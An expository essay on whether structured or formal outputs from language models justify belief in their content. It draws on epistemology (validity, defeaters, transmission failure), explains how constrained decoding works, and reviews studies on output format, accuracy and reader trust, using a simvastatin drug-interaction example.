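# Whether structured or formal outputs from language models can justify belief in their content

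## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text it already has. People ask these programs about medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects, and the answers often have a fixed layout, such as a filled-in form, a list of numbered premises, or a proof in code that another program checks. These answers are called structured outputs. They look more rigorous than a loose paragraph, and the question is whether they also give a reader a better reason to believe their content. This question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and most of the vocabulary needed to answer it is older than computers.

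### Two answers with the same form

Take a patient who uses simvastatin, a statin, to lower her cholesterol, and who has just come home with an antibiotic. She asks a model whether the antibiotic will change the amount of simvastatin in her blood. An enzyme named CYP3A4 breaks simvastatin down, so a drug that blocks the enzyme ("inhibits" it, in the language of pharmacology) lets simvastatin build up. Suppose the antibiotic is clarithromycin and the model answers:

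1. Any drug that strongly inhibits CYP3A4 raises blood levels of simvastatin.
2. Clarithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4.
3. Therefore clarithromycin raises blood levels of simvastatin.

Suppose instead that the antibiotic is azithromycin, which belongs to the same family of drugs, and the model answers:

1. Any drug that strongly inhibits CYP3A4 raises blood levels of simvastatin.
2. Azithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4.
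3. Therefore azithromycin raises blood levels of simvastatin.

The arguments are worded identically except for the name of the drug, but the pharmacology differs. The FDA, the United States drug regulator, lists clarithromycin as a strong inhibitor of CYP3A, the enzyme group that includes CYP3A4. It lists simvastatin as a "sensitive substrate", meaning that a patient's total exposure to it rises at least fivefold when a strong inhibitor is present. On those definitions the shared first premise is close to true by stipulation, so nearly all the information is in the second premise. *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015) cites measured increases of roughly tenfold. In Britain, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins* tells prescribers to stop simvastatin for as long as the patient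 takes clarithromycin.

According to the same guidance, azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4 and is not expected to raise statin levels, although there are rare reports of muscle breakdown in people who took it with some statins. Pfizer's *Clinical Pharmacology* gives a direct measurement for a related drug, atorvastatin. In 12 people, atorvastatin exposure with azithromycin was 1.01 times exposure without it, where 1 means no effect. The FDA's table omits azithromycin, but that proves little because the agency offers the table as examples, not a complete list.

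Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact all true. Both drug arguments are valid, but only the clarithromycin argument is sound. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains, most logicians hold that validity depends entirely on logical form, which is what remains of an argument after one takes out the words for particular things and properties. Both drug arguments have the form "every F is G; a is F; therefore a is G". An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the evidence that azithromycin does not affect simvastatin has to come from pharmacology, not just from the argument's false premise.

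### Truth, justification and knowledge

A claim is true if it matches the facts. Clarithromycin raised simvastatin levels before anyone measured the effect, and would do so even if nobody believed it. Justification is what makes it reasonable for someone to believe a claim, and a justified belief can still be false. For example, a patient whose pharmacist has been right for twenty years is justified in believing what he tells her today, even if he has misread the label and is wrong.

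Knowledge requires more than either. On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows a claim if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier produced cases that meet all three conditions but do not seem to be knowledge, and philosophers have argued over how to repair the analysis ever since, as PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* describes. For example, a printer might accidentally swap two rows in a reliable reference book, so that the entry for erythromycin, another antibiotic, appears under clarithromycin's name. The reader looks up clarithromycin and finds a warning against taking it with simvastatin. Her belief is true, because both antibiotics carry that warning, and justified, because the book is reliable, but she is right by luck. The current Stanford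 entry reports that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. This is one reason to ask whether structured outputs can justify belief, since answering that question does not require settling the dispute over knowledge.

The justification that matters here is the reader's. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) argues that it is a category mistake to credit a language model with knowledge in the traditional sense, since a model has no beliefs and so nothing to justify. Many philosophers would contest that. But even if it is right, a reader could still be justified in believing what a model outputs, just as someone who reads a thermometer can be justified in believing that the room is cold, though the thermometer has no beliefs. Philosophers disagree about where this justification could come from. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind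 it usually yields true beliefs, and there is a separate debate about testimony, which is learning something by being told it.

### Having a good reason and using it

Epistemologists distinguish propositional justification, which is having good reasons to believe a claim, from doxastic justification, which is believing the claim because of those reasons. Turri illustrates the difference in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* with two jurors who have both followed a murder trial closely and have strong evidence that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of that evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification for the verdict, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified.

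The patient with the clarithromycin answer can be in either juror's position. She may have looked up the second premise and seen that the conclusion follows. Or she may have the official guidance open in another window, unread, and believe the answer because its numbered premises look like an expert's work. In both cases her belief is true and good reasons for it are available to her.

Turri goes further and argues, against the usual view, that a belief based on good reasons can still be unjustified, because a person can handle those reasons badly. His Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses ordinary logic, but Lacy uses a rule that lets him infer any claim from any two others, and this time the conclusion happens to follow. On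 Turri's account, Lacy's belief is not justified, although his premises are as good as Ponens's. A reader who accepts whatever comes after two numbered lines and a "therefore" is using a rule very like Lacy's, and she would accept an invalid argument as easily as the azithromycin one. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the requirement that a justified belief be based on the believer's good reasons, but both sides accept the distinction between having support for a claim and having used it.

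### Losing a justification

A defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who stirs a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" into her coffee and tastes salt. She was justified in believing that the bowl held sugar until she tasted the coffee.

The salty taste is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the belief false. The NHS guidance is also one for a patient who had believed the azithromycin answer. An undercutting defeater instead breaks the connection between the reason and the claim, and the claim may still be true. For example, Mesgarpour and colleagues studied 28,484 clarithromycin prescriptions in the records of an Austrian health insurer. Hospital admission or death within 30 days was 2.11 times as common among patients who were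 also taking a statin that CYP3A4 breaks down, which looks like a reason to blame the combination. However, the patients on statins were 66 years old on average, against 47 for the others, and far more of them had heart disease. After the researchers adjusted for age, heart disease, diabetes and other antibiotics, the ratio fell to 1.02. The raw figure is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim that the combination put people in hospital.

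A defeater can itself be defeated. The Austrian researchers concede that some doctors may have told patients to pause the statin, which would have hidden a real effect. They also cite a Canadian study of older people in which hospital admissions for muscle breakdown were about twice as common with clarithromycin or erythromycin as with azithromycin. Neither point affects the clarithromycin argument above, because its conclusion is about blood levels, not hospital admissions.

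### How a model writes the form and the content

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product, over every position t, of P(xₜ | question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This loop produces the numeral "2.", the word "azithromycin", the adverb "strongly" and the "therefore" alike. In the basic design, no separate component works out the pharmacology first and passes it to another for layout. Developers may add search tools that bring in outside text, or a filter that blocks any token that would break a required format. The filter ensures the correct format, but the choice among the remaining tokens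 still depends on the same probabilities as before. Since the loop can produce a perfectly formed answer based on a false premise, the form is no sign that some other process has checked the content. Krzanowski and Lipińska draw a stronger conclusion from a similar description, that models do not engage with meaning at all. The mechanism alone cannot establish this, because a program that predicts text may still be very accurate about drugs.

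### Five kinds of structured output

The kinds below run roughly from the one where an outside check can establish least to the one where it can establish most.

| Kind | What it offers the reader | What an outside check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema | An answer in named fields that software can read | That every field is present and holds the right type of entry |
| Numbered argument | Premises and conclusion on separate lines | Whether the conclusion follows, in a careful reader's judgement, and which premises need looking up |
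| Symbolic logic | The argument in symbols with fixed meanings | Whether each step follows, by mechanical rule |
| Reasoning trace | The working that led to the answer | Whether the steps hold up and, through experiments on the model, whether they had anything to do with the answer |
| Machine-checked proof | A complete derivation of a formal statement | That every step follows from fixed rules and axioms, with no gap for a reader to fill |

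Most of the forms in this table can contain the azithromycin error without it being caught. A data form, for example, might list the drug, the strength of inhibition as "strong" and the confidence as 0.97, and any program that checks the format would accept it. The confidence field deserves particular suspicion. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) asked two OpenAI models, both since superseded, how confident they were in their answers. On a sample of 200 school-level arithmetic problems, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 0.92 but got only 24% right. When it was given a correct worked explanation, its accuracy rose to 97%, while its stated confidence rose only to 0.99. Newer models may well do better, but the number in a confidence field is generated text like the rest of the output, so it needs to be compared with results before it can be relied on.

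The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is hard to place in the order. It could reasonably go lower, because checks on it are much messier than checks on symbolic logic. It keeps its place because, unlike the numbered argument and the symbols, it offers an account of how the answer came about. Researchers can test that account by changing the working or the question and seeing what happens to the answer.

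Even the last row needs careful interpretation outside mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. It would accept the azithromycin argument if the author wrote both premises in as assumptions, but its acceptance would show only that the conclusion follows from those premises.

### Three things structure can do

The structure of an answer can be evidence that its content is true. Kim and colleagues borrow a standard definition from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background information θ, if and only if P(H | E, θ) is greater than P(H | θ). If E is the structure of an answer and H is the claim it makes, then by Bayes' theorem the structure confirms the claim exactly when the model is more likely to produce that structure if the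 claim is true than if it is false. A model that filled in a "source" field only when it had found a source would meet this condition, provided that true claims have findable sources more often than false ones do. A model instructed to answer every question in numbered premises would not meet it, because the model produces that layout with near certainty whether the claim is true or false, so the layout does not change the probability of the claim.

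Structure can also make checking possible. The numbered azithromycin argument is wrong, but the error is alone on the second line, in words that a patient can take to a pharmacist. A fluent paragraph might have buried the same mistake in a subordinate clause. The layout can help in this way even if it isn't evidence of anything. But someone has to be able to do the check, and it is debatable what the reader has gained if nobody does it.

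Structure can also make a reader more confident in a claim without making the claim more probable or prompting anyone to check it. To the reader, this may feel the same as having followed a good argument.

A single output can do more than one of these things at once, and it can do different ones for different readers. A mathematician may be able to inspect a proof in Lean, while other readers may only be impressed by it. The question is therefore which of these things a given structure does, and for whom. In particular, when does it give readers a justification for the content that they would otherwise lack, and if they come to believe the content, is it because of that justification or because the output looks rigorous? The answers may differ between mathematics and ordinary matters of fact. A mathematical proof starts from axioms and definitions that the checker can read, whereas the second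 premise about azithromycin is a claim about an enzyme, which someone has to investigate to learn whether it is true.

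## What valid form adds to a claim

A valid argument can carry justification from its premises to its conclusion, which epistemologists call transmission. A courier who has weighed two parcels at 3 and 4 kilograms can conclude that together they weigh 7, and her reasons for trusting the two readings are also reasons for believing the total. She does not need to weigh the parcels together, but the arithmetic gives her no new reason to trust the scales. Similarly, the valid form of the azithromycin argument gives the patient no reason to believe its premise about the enzyme.

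Adding a premise can also make any argument valid. "It is Tuesday, therefore the bridge is safe" is invalid, but it becomes valid if we add the premise "If it is Tuesday, the bridge is safe." That premise needs as much support as the conclusion did.

### Carroll's regress

Extra premises cannot by themselves make someone accept a conclusion, as Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other; two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing; therefore the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not yet the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes this down as a third premise, but the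 Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then the conclusion is true, and after that a fifth.

In *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, Weatherson reads Carroll as showing that rules of inference are different from premises, because turning every rule into a premise starts a regress. He adds that Carroll leaves open which rules there must be, and that one might be enough.

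Writing "therefore" or naming a rule in a structured output does not make the inference for the reader, who still has to infer the conclusion from the premises. A proof checker avoids the regress of needing another rule to apply each stated rule, because its rules are built into how the program runs rather than added as lines in the proof.

### How doubt adds up

Most premises about the world are less than certain, and in a valid argument the doubts can accumulate. Ernest Adams and Howard Levine (1975) define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In symbols, with u(X) = 1 − P(X),

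u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false, because the sum counts cases with more than one false premise multiple times.

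If each premise of a valid argument has a probability of 0.95, each has an uncertainty of 0.05. With five premises, the uncertainties add up to 0.25, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.75. With twenty premises, they add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

| Number of premises, each at 0.95 | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | Chance that all the premises are true, if they are independent |
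|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

A lottery with twenty tickets and one winner shows that the worst case can happen. Each ticket has a 0.95 chance of losing. The twenty premises "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on together imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. If the argument uses only tickets 1 to 5, the conclusion that none of them will win has a probability of exactly 0.75. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, and Adams and Levine point out that it depends on the conclusion having many premises.

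The situation is better when the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of the others. The probability that all twenty are true is then about 0.36 (0.95^20), and the conclusion is at least that probable. It may be far more probable, since a conclusion can be true when a premise is false, but any reason to think so would have to come from outside the argument.

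A longer formal argument can therefore support its conclusion less well than a shorter one. Only the premises the argument needs add uncertainty, because a reader can drop the rest, and steps that follow validly from earlier lines add none. But a loose paragraph that relies on the same twenty assumptions without stating them is no more reliable than the formal argument that lists them.

People do not seem to add up these doubts reliably. *Reasoning from uncertain premises* describes an experiment in which 40 adults judged the likelihood of a conclusion drawn from two uncertain premises. Most often they gave it the same likelihood as the weaker premise, or a lower one, and individuals were inconsistent. With two premises at 0.95, using the weaker premise's likelihood causes little error, because the conclusion's probability must be at least 0.90. With twenty such premises, the same method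 would give a probability of 0.95 to the claim that every ticket in a twenty-ticket lottery will lose.

### Valid arguments that give no new reason

Even an argument with very probable premises may give no new reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose an employee receives an email with payment instructions, apparently from her company's accounts department, and asks a model whether an impostor sent it. The model answers:

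1. The accounts department sent this email.
2. If the accounts department sent this email, an impostor did not send it.
3. Therefore an impostor did not send this email.

The argument is valid, and line 2 is true by the meaning of "impostor". But the model's only evidence for line 1 is the department's name at the top of the email, which an impostor would also have put there. So the name supports line 1 only if the employee already has some reason to think she is not dealing with an impostor.

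Suppose that of 1,000 emails with payment instructions, the accounts department sends 480, impostors send 20 and other people send 500. Every email from the department or an impostor carries the department's name, and no other email does. Before the employee sees the name, the premise that the department sent the email has a probability of 48%, and the conclusion that an impostor did not send it has a probability of 98%. The department sent 480 of the 500 emails that carry its name, so seeing the name raises the probability of the premise to 96% but lowers the probability of the conclusion to 96%.

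Philosophers call this transmission failure. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* quote Crispin Wright's diagnosis: transmission may fail when someone has justification for the premises only because she already has it for the conclusion. Whether it fails depends on the evidence, not on the wording of the argument. The entry illustrates this with a girl who has an identical twin. An observer who goes by the girl's looks cannot use "this is Jessica" to establish that the girl is not the twin, but an observer who has seen Jessica's name in the girl's passport can. Similarly, if the employee phones the accounts department and it confirms sending the email, the model's three lines become a good argument without any change in the text.

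Philosophers disagree about how widely Wright's diagnosis applies. The standard test case is G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, roughly "here is a hand, so there are things outside the mind". On Wright's view, seeing a hand supports the premise only for someone who already has justification for accepting that there is an external world, and he thinks people sometimes have such justification for background assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes a reply from Moore's sympathisers. They say the proof can justify its conclusion even though it cannot resolve doubt, meaning that it cannot justify the conclusion for someone who starts out disbelieving it or suspending judgement. Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, set out three conditions for transmission and use a probabilistic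 counterexample to argue that Wright's analysis partly conflicts with them.

The reply on Moore's behalf would not help the employee much. She asked the model because she was in doubt, and the argument cannot resolve that doubt.

### How software enforces a data schema

A data schema comes with a different guarantee, which is about layout. The usual format is JSON, a way of writing data as named fields with values. A schema lists the fields that an answer must contain, the type of entry that belongs in each and sometimes the permitted values. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company makes its models comply. After training on complicated schemas, its model followed them 93% of the time in the company's own tests. OpenAI then added a technique called constrained decoding, which brought the figure to 100%. It works as follows:

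1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which strings of characters fit the schema.
2. After each token, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next. An opening brace is allowed at the start of a JSON object, for example, but not halfway through the name of a field.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.
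4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and returns to step 2.

A grammar constraint changes the model's probability for a token s from P(s) to P(s)/Z if the grammar allows s, and to 0 if it doesn't, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

A form might have a field for how strongly azithromycin inhibits the enzyme, with each permitted value a single token for simplicity. Suppose the model gives "strong" a probability of 0.5 and "none", the correct value, 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 going to tokens that do not fit the form. The filter removes those tokens and divides the other probabilities by their total, Z = 0.8, so "strong" rises to 0.625 and "none" to 0.375. The wrong value is still five thirds as likely as the right one. If the developer left "none" out of the permitted values, the form could not contain the right answer.

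The guarantee therefore covers syntax only. In its current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that no required field will be missing and no value will fall outside a permitted list. The output can still break these rules if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the values could still be wrong, such as a mistaken step in an equation.

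### Whether a required format changes accuracy

Constrained decoding does not check the values, but a required format could still affect how often they are right. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that requiring a format often made reasoning worse. On a set of school-level arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and 49% when the prompt specified them. The largest fall, from 87% to 23% for Claude 3 Haiku, is hard to interpret because about 60% of that model's JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89% throughout, and JSON improved its score on a medical diagnosis task that required choosing from a list of diseases.

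"Let Me Speak Freely?" identified one cause of lower accuracy under format restrictions in another task, which asked models to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always gave its answer before its reasons, so the reasons could not improve the answer.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool but did not mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt's employer makes software for structured generation, so he had an interest in the result, but the flaw is real. He reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored higher on each, with 0.78 against 0.77, 0.77 against 0.73, and 0.44 against 0.41. These margins are small. The 0.04 gap on the last-letter test, which has 150 questions, is six answers. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance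 of LLMs*, called the rebuttal compelling but still concluded that structure can do harm.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, which the earlier dispute had not distinguished. It tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly.

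Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when they answered in JSON. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 percentage points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format. Sometimes it filled the answer field with a remark about proceeding to solve the problem by algebra, which still fit the required format.

The size of the schema matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard mathematics problems and a 1,774-character description of the required fields. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% with this schema, mainly because about half its answers hit the length limit. With a higher limit it scored 84%. With a short schema that had one field for reasoning, it scored 90.3%, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the same model did no worse with a simple form. The score of GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell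 from 62.3% to 34.3%, even though none of its answers hit the limit.

Fan's explanation is that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, and that stronger models have spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.7% in JSON and 89.3% in free text, seems to support this. But when Fan later repeated the long-schema test on Sonnet, it scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes in the provider's service. That may be right, but they still make the evidence about stronger models less reliable.

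Two other works from 2026 disagree about enforcement. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that enforcing a schema cannot lower accuracy if the correct answer fits the schema and the model's reasoning stays the same. Enforcement then removes only wrong or unreadable answers, so the probability of the correct one cannot fall. In the paper's tests on open-weight models, enforcement consistently maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that included something the developer already knew about the answer, such as the fact that it has exactly four letters.

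By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 percentage points, while asking for JSON without enforcing it changed scores by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes the reasoning stays the same, and a grammar applied from the first token can change the reasoning.

Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and then put the result into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this approach significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In Fan's tests, it recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy for the two models that had lost the most.

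All these experiments compare average accuracy between formats. Those averages help a developer choose a format, but they do not help a reader decide whether a particular well-formed answer is true.

### What form gives a reader

Form is more useful to a reader who examines the argument. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether she owes rent for July, and it answers:

1. The tenant gave notice on 31 May.
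2. The tenant moved out on 30 June.
3. Therefore the tenant owes rent for July.

The conclusion does not follow unless she adds a premise such as "the lease requires two months' notice, and rent is due until the notice runs out". The same kind of addition made the argument about the bridge valid. Adding the premise gives her no reason to believe the conclusion, but she now knows what to look up in the lease.

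She can also find contradictions without knowing any housing law. If one line of a longer answer gives the notice period as two months and another gives it as one, at least one of them is false. By Adams and Levine's theorem, the uncertainties of contradictory premises must add up to at least 1, so at least one of these lines has a probability of 0.5 or less. The contradiction also means that the answer's validity doesn't support its conclusion, since in standard logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Finding no contradiction proves much less, because false claims can be consistent with each other.

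Finally, if the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. Suppose the tenant has added the missing premise, making the argument valid, and then finds a letter in which the landlord confirms that she owes nothing for July. If the letter is right, at least one of the three premises is false, and she has only those to check. A data form might contain the same claims in fields for the notice date, the notice period and the rent owed without showing that the rent depends on the other two. She could correct the notice period to one month, leave "rent owed for July: yes" unchanged, and the form would still fit its schema.

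## Why formal-looking answers persuade

The tenant gained something from her numbered argument because she went through it line by line. Many readers don't do this, and a neat layout may raise their confidence anyway. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the layout carries any information about truth. A short sceptical argument concludes that it carries none:

1. A feature of an answer is evidence that the answer is true only if the feature is likelier in true answers than in false ones.
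2. A language model can give a false answer the same formal layout as a true one.
3. Therefore a formal layout is no evidence that a model's answer is true.

The first premise restates the earlier condition from Bayes' theorem, and odds show how much difference a feature makes. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 gives odds of 7 to 3. In this form, the theorem is:

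P(right | layout) / P(wrong | layout) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(layout | right) / P(layout | wrong)]

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 70% of certain mathematics questions correctly, and writes a tidy proof in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a tidy proof raises the odds that the answer is right from 7:3 to 21:3, a probability of 0.875. An untidy answer lowers the probability to 0.25. But if the model writes a tidy proof in 95% of both its right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and a tidy proof leaves the probability at 0.7.

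The sceptical argument is invalid as it stands. Its second premise is only that a model can give a false answer a formal layout, but the conclusion requires that it does this as often for false answers as for true ones. Suppose a model wrote tidy proofs for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The premise would be true, but a tidy proof would still be weak evidence that an answer was right. If 70% of the model's answers were right overall, a tidy proof would raise the probability from 0.70 to about 0.72. The sceptic therefore needs evidence of how often each layout accompanies right answers, which may differ between models, layouts and subjects.

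### When form took skill

Among human authors, formal notation was probably a sign of competence that even readers who could not follow a proof could use. Someone who could write a proof in correct notation had usually spent years learning mathematics, and that training also made them more likely to get the theorem right. The sign was always imperfect, though, because anyone can copy a formula.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether adding a meaningless equation to an abstract makes the research seem better. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree, and asked them to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He chose one abstract at random and added a final sentence with an equation from an unrelated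 paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract, but the abstract that contained it scored 4.7 points higher on average, a small effect of about a fifth of the standard deviation.

The effect varied widely by field. The equation raised ratings by an average of 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among the 31 in other fields such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, ratings fell by 1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Eriksson also lists medicine as unaffected, but only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to tell, and the equation raised their ratings by 3.0 points on average. The effect was no weaker among people who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100, so experience of reading research did not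 seem to protect people.

These participants may have been reasonable. The added sentence mentioned a mathematical model, and an honest author who mentioned one would have done extra work. Many of them apparently could not see that the model had nothing to do with the study. Eriksson thinks this is because they lacked mathematical training, but he did not test that explanation.

### Form in a model's answers

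A language model can easily produce notation whether or not the content is right. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models learn patterns of explanation from human writing, such as using "because" to introduce a reason, and reproduce them without verifying what they explain. On this account, an answer can look reasoned because it imitates the writing of people who had reasoned, even if nobody has examined its claims.

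Floridi and colleagues also note that models solve more multi-step problems when a prompt asks them to work step by step. They attribute this to worked steps accompanying correct solutions in the training text. So form does have some connection to accuracy, but the connection is a difference between answers with steps and answers without them, and a reader whose model always writes out its steps cannot make that comparison.

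In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared the style of 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had a higher ratio of rhetorical devices to wording that ties claims to evidence, and they grouped phrases in threes nearly twice as often as the experts. They also used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without identifying a particular doubt. Some of this may come from the prompts, which told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The results fit the sceptic's view, but they don't show that models write false and true answers in the same way, because Bakhshi didn't measure accuracy.

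A model that makes a mistake on a hard problem may also be more likely to leave out a field, in which case a complete form is some evidence of a right answer. Constrained decoding can remove this evidence by making the model fill in the field regardless. Once nearly every answer fits the schema, the fit no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that three models, since replaced by newer ones, had information about which of their answers were right, but that their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it to readers. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its own answer. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, without that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For both the models and the readers,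 they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

### Length, tone and visible reasoning

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, about 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. Readers' score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, and the statistical test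 favoured no difference.

Wording also strongly affected readers' confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's own probability, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A phrase like "I am not sure" can therefore be evidence, if developers tie it to something that varies with accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, though, the readers' final answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one.

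*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied people who had information that the model lacked. In the preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, predicted whether the candidate would be hired, read a model's recommendation and then predicted again. They earned money for correct predictions. In the second half, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other ratings in the formula that determined the outcome. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating.

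This was an undercutting defeater for the model's recommendation, and people responded to it. Agreement with the model fell from 88.7% to 77.3% among those who saw the recommendation without any reasoning. It fell less, from 90–91% to 81–82%, among those who also saw the model's reasoning. The personality rating also improved their accuracy less, by 16.2 percentage points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning, compared with 18.2 when no reasoning was shown.

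These effects are modest, and the length of the reasoning made no difference to agreement, unlike in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the longer text repeated itself. Chen and colleagues made the extensive version from three lines of reasoning that all ended in the same recommendation, and the brief version from the first of them.

Whether readers already agree with an answer may matter more than its length or quality. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in models' reasoning about moral situations and showed the reasoning to 800 people. Participants who agreed with the outcome often trusted the reasoning regardless of its flaws. A confident tone made them scrutinise the reasoning less, but hardly changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it.

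### When explanations help people catch errors

Some features of an answer help readers reject it when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

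People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. So some readers notice contradictions without being told to look for them. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who depended on contradictions to spot errors would have missed the other nine.

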